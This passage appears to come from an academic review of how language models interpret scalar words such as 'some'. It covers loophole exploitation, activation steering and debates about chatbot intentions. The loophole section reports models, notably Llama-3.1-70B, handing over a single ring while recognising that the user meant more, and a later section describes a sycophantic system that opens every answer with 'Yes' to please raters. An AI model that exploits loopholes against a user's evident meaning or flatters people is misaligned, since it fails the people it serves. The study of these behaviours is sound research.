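None of the tasks tested implicature, and Sieker and Zarrieß warn that their results may not extend to it. In an equivalent test for "some", an experimenter would tell a model that every student had passed and see whether it reported "all", then ask it to judge somebody else's report that "some" had passed.

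### Asking for some rings and getting one

A model may also identify what a speaker meant and act on a different reading. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told models that they owned several objects, should keep as many as possible, and had to comply with the user's requests. The user then asked for "some gold rings", for example. Handing over one ring satisfies both instructions if "some" means "at least one", though the user probably wanted more.

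A separate multiple-choice question tested whether the models could tell if the user wanted one object or more than one. Eleven of the 14 models answered "more than one" every time. One of them, Llama-3.1-70B, still gave away a single object in 318 of 480 trials, so an experimenter who had only counted the objects given away would have concluded that it read "some" literally. Gemini 2.0 Flash also tended to give one, while the Qwen models gave more.

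However, the question about intention was easy because "rings" is plural, so a model could answer "more than one" from the grammar alone. The answer also came from a separate prompt, so it doesn't show that Llama used this information when it gave away one ring. In one example, Llama wrote that "some" was ambiguous and chose the smallest number, but its written reasoning may not reflect how it produced the answer. Llama also had instructions to keep as many objects as possible, so its choice shows how it handled conflicting instructions, not a preference of its own.

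A card game in the same study controlled better for fixed readings. Under one rule, a player scored 10 points for a card that "is diamond-shaped and has white background or has a letter 'H'", and 90 otherwise. A black heart with an H scores 10 if the H is enough by itself, and 90 if the card must also be a diamond. A second version swapped the two scores. A model that always read the rule the same way would gain on one version and lose on the other, ending up at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 but far below 100, so its reading depended partly on which reading earned more points. It followed unambiguous rules 93 per cent of the time.

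People also use loopholes, but earlier research found that they take account of who is asking. Choi and colleagues gave models 36 stories from that research, in which the request came from a boss, a colleague or a subordinate. They found no consistent effect of who asked. Llama-3.1-70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash generally gave away one object whether it was cheap or expensive, and whether they had ten or ten thousand. Most other models gave away more when they had more.

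Choi and colleagues note that their use of scalar implicature is unusual. The models had to choose between "one" and "more than one", whereas most experiments on "some" are about the inference to "not all". The result is still relevant to those experiments because it shows that a model's action can be poor evidence of which reading it would attribute to the speaker.

### Changing the activity inside a model

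Researchers can also try to change a model's internal activity, the long lists of numbers that it computes as it processes a sentence. Cho (2026), in *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity*, did this for 121 word pairs in four open models. Each item had three sentences, such as "Some pets prefer to sleep in the sun" and versions beginning with "All pets" and "Not all pets". Cho shifted the numbers for the first sentence:

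h′(x) = h(x) + αv

Here h(x) is the model's activations for sentence x, taken from several layers. The direction v is the activations for "not all" sentences minus those for "all" sentences, and α sets the size of the shift. Cho counted a sentence as enriched if its shifted activations were more similar to those for the "not all" version than to those for the "all" version.

One condition used the same α for every pair. The other used five strengths based on how readily people draw each inference, so "some" got a large shift and "intelligent" a small one. Both conditions produced many more enriched readings. Cho then checked whether pairs that ranked high before the shift still ranked high afterwards.

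| Model | Correlation with original ranking, same push for all | Correlation with original ranking, graded push |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2 | −0.01 | 0.27 |
| Gemma2 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| OLMo | −0.02 | 0.38 |

The experiment does not establish Cho's conclusion that the models' internal activity encodes the differences between scalar words, because much of the result follows from the method. Let p and l be the vectors for the "not all" and "all" versions. If they have about the same length, a sentence counts as enriched when h′ · (p − l) is positive, and the shift adds αv · (p − l) to this product. The added term is positive whenever p − l points roughly the same way as v. Since v was made from such differences, an increase in enriched readings is close to guaranteed.

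The differences in strength came from human data, so they cannot show that the model had learned them. The better correlations are more interesting, but they may have improved only because a smaller push leaves more of the original ranking intact. Cho could test this by assigning the same five strengths to the word pairs at random. If the correlations stayed near 0.38, the human grades would have contributed nothing to the improvement.

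Cho also shifted numbers already extracted from the model, without changing the model's own processing. The outcome, a similarity score, may not reflect the interpretations that users get, as Cho acknowledges. A stronger experiment would change the model's activity while it was working and then ask it whether the speaker meant "not all". If the change affected "some" but not "only some", as the dots did in Marty and Chemla's experiment, that would be good evidence that it had targeted something specific to the inference.

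### Whether a model has to intend anything

Some philosophers think that no such experiment could show a model communicating in Grice's sense. In 1957 Grice analysed meaning something as intending to affect an audience by getting it to recognise that very intention. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, set out the difficulty as three claims that cannot all be true:

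1. What chatbots write is meaningful.
2. Writing is meaningful only if the writer has communicative intentions.
3. Chatbots have no communicative intentions.

They support the third claim from how developers train chatbots. Training favours texts that score well on a model of human raters' preferences, and a high score need not depend on getting a particular idea across. Suppose a user asks whether P or Q is right and adds, "I think it's P." A flattering system might start its answer with "Yes" whichever is right, saying "Yes, it's P" or "Yes, it's Q", because raters like "yes". *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) adds that communicative intentions are fairly stable and fit a person's other aims and beliefs, whereas a model's answer to the same prompt can change from one run to the next.

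*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) accepts the second and third claims and rejects the first. It argues that intentions are needed to determine which linguistic conventions apply on a given occasion. Stone and Stojnić reject the second claim instead. In their example, a doctor points at a room and says that "she" should have her medication in two hours, unaware that the patients have swapped rooms and that his watch has stopped. The nurse who treats the wrong patient at the wrong time has still followed his instructions, because his words had a meaning he did not intend. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) also suggests that intentions may be only one source of meaning.

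This is a good defence of literal meaning, but it doesn't extend to implicature. Conventions can give a chatbot's "Some students passed" its ordinary literal meaning without settling whether the chatbot implicates "not all", because, on Grice's account, implicature depends on what the speaker means. Stone and Stojnić deliberately leave open whether a chatbot itself means anything.

Others define intention by what it does. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) distinguishes two senses of intent: producing words from an internal representation of their meaning, and planning towards a goal. It argues that models have intent in the first sense, because the relations between their internal states work like relations between concepts and determine what they write. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) replies to the demand for intentions by arguing that the human operator usually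 supplies the goal and that much of pragmatics is a matter of convention. It adds that if having goals were the test of understanding, a simple scripted dialogue program could count as understanding more than a capable language model.

A functionalist can extend this approach to Grice. If a system infers "not all" from "some" when, and only when, the speaker knows the facts and "all" would be relevant, it does what the theory requires of a hearer. Grice himself did not require hearers to work through the reasoning behind the inference. The opposing view is that recognising an intention means representing it as somebody's intention, and that a system could respond correctly to changes in the speaker's knowledge and in relevance without representing it that way.

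Most of the experiments avoid part of this dispute because the model is the hearer and the imagined speaker is a person. Whether models have intentions of their own matters for what they write, but much less for whether they can work out what Laura meant. Experimenters also apply the functionalist standard to people, since nobody observes a participant recognising an intention. But there is plenty of independent evidence that people think about other minds, so the same pattern of answers supports a stronger conclusion about a person than about a model. When tested on "some", most of the models in Kou's study did not meet even the functionalist standard, because their answers hardly depended on what the speaker had checked.

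### Using models to test theories about people

Linguists might still learn something about human inference from a model that doesn't work the way people do. Tsvilodub and colleagues used their hidden-box results to compare three theories of what people infer from "or". The theories differ on whether these inferences are implicatures, and on whether a hearer can infer that each colour is possible without first inferring that the speaker is uncertain about each.

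| Theory | Are the inferences implicatures? | Possibility without uncertainty? |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional implicature account | Yes | No |
| Revised implicature account | Yes | Yes |
| Non-implicature account | No | Yes |

Most of the models agreed with people on the second question, which is evidence against the traditional account but does not distinguish between the other two. Tsvilodub and colleagues stress that all three are theories of people, not of how models work, and advise interpreting the model results cautiously.

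They suggest that to draw firmer conclusions, researchers should check that a model performs consistently across related inferences and examine all its answers, including its errors and its performance on control sentences. It would also help to know more about how the model reaches its answers. Researchers should also compare models of different sizes with children of different ages, to see whether only larger models handle the inferences that children learn late. Their own models fell short on consistency and on the control sentences.

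Even a model that met every condition would have learned from text written by people. If people infer possibility without uncertainty, their writing may reflect that pattern, and a model could learn it regardless of how people make the inference. The model's agreement with people would then largely duplicate the human evidence and add little independent support.

Models are more useful for testing claims about what an inference requires. Hu and colleagues point out that if models could handle pragmatic tasks but failed at reasoning about other minds, this would count against the view that pragmatics strictly depends on such reasoning. The controls for memorised items and word associations would be very important here, because a model that succeeded by a shortcut would provide no evidence against that view. Researchers can also change what a model learns from, which they cannot do with a child.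 Hu and colleagues propose training models on text with and without words such as "know" and "believe", to see whether that changes how well the models reason about other minds. Researchers could then give the same models the test with Laura's letters.
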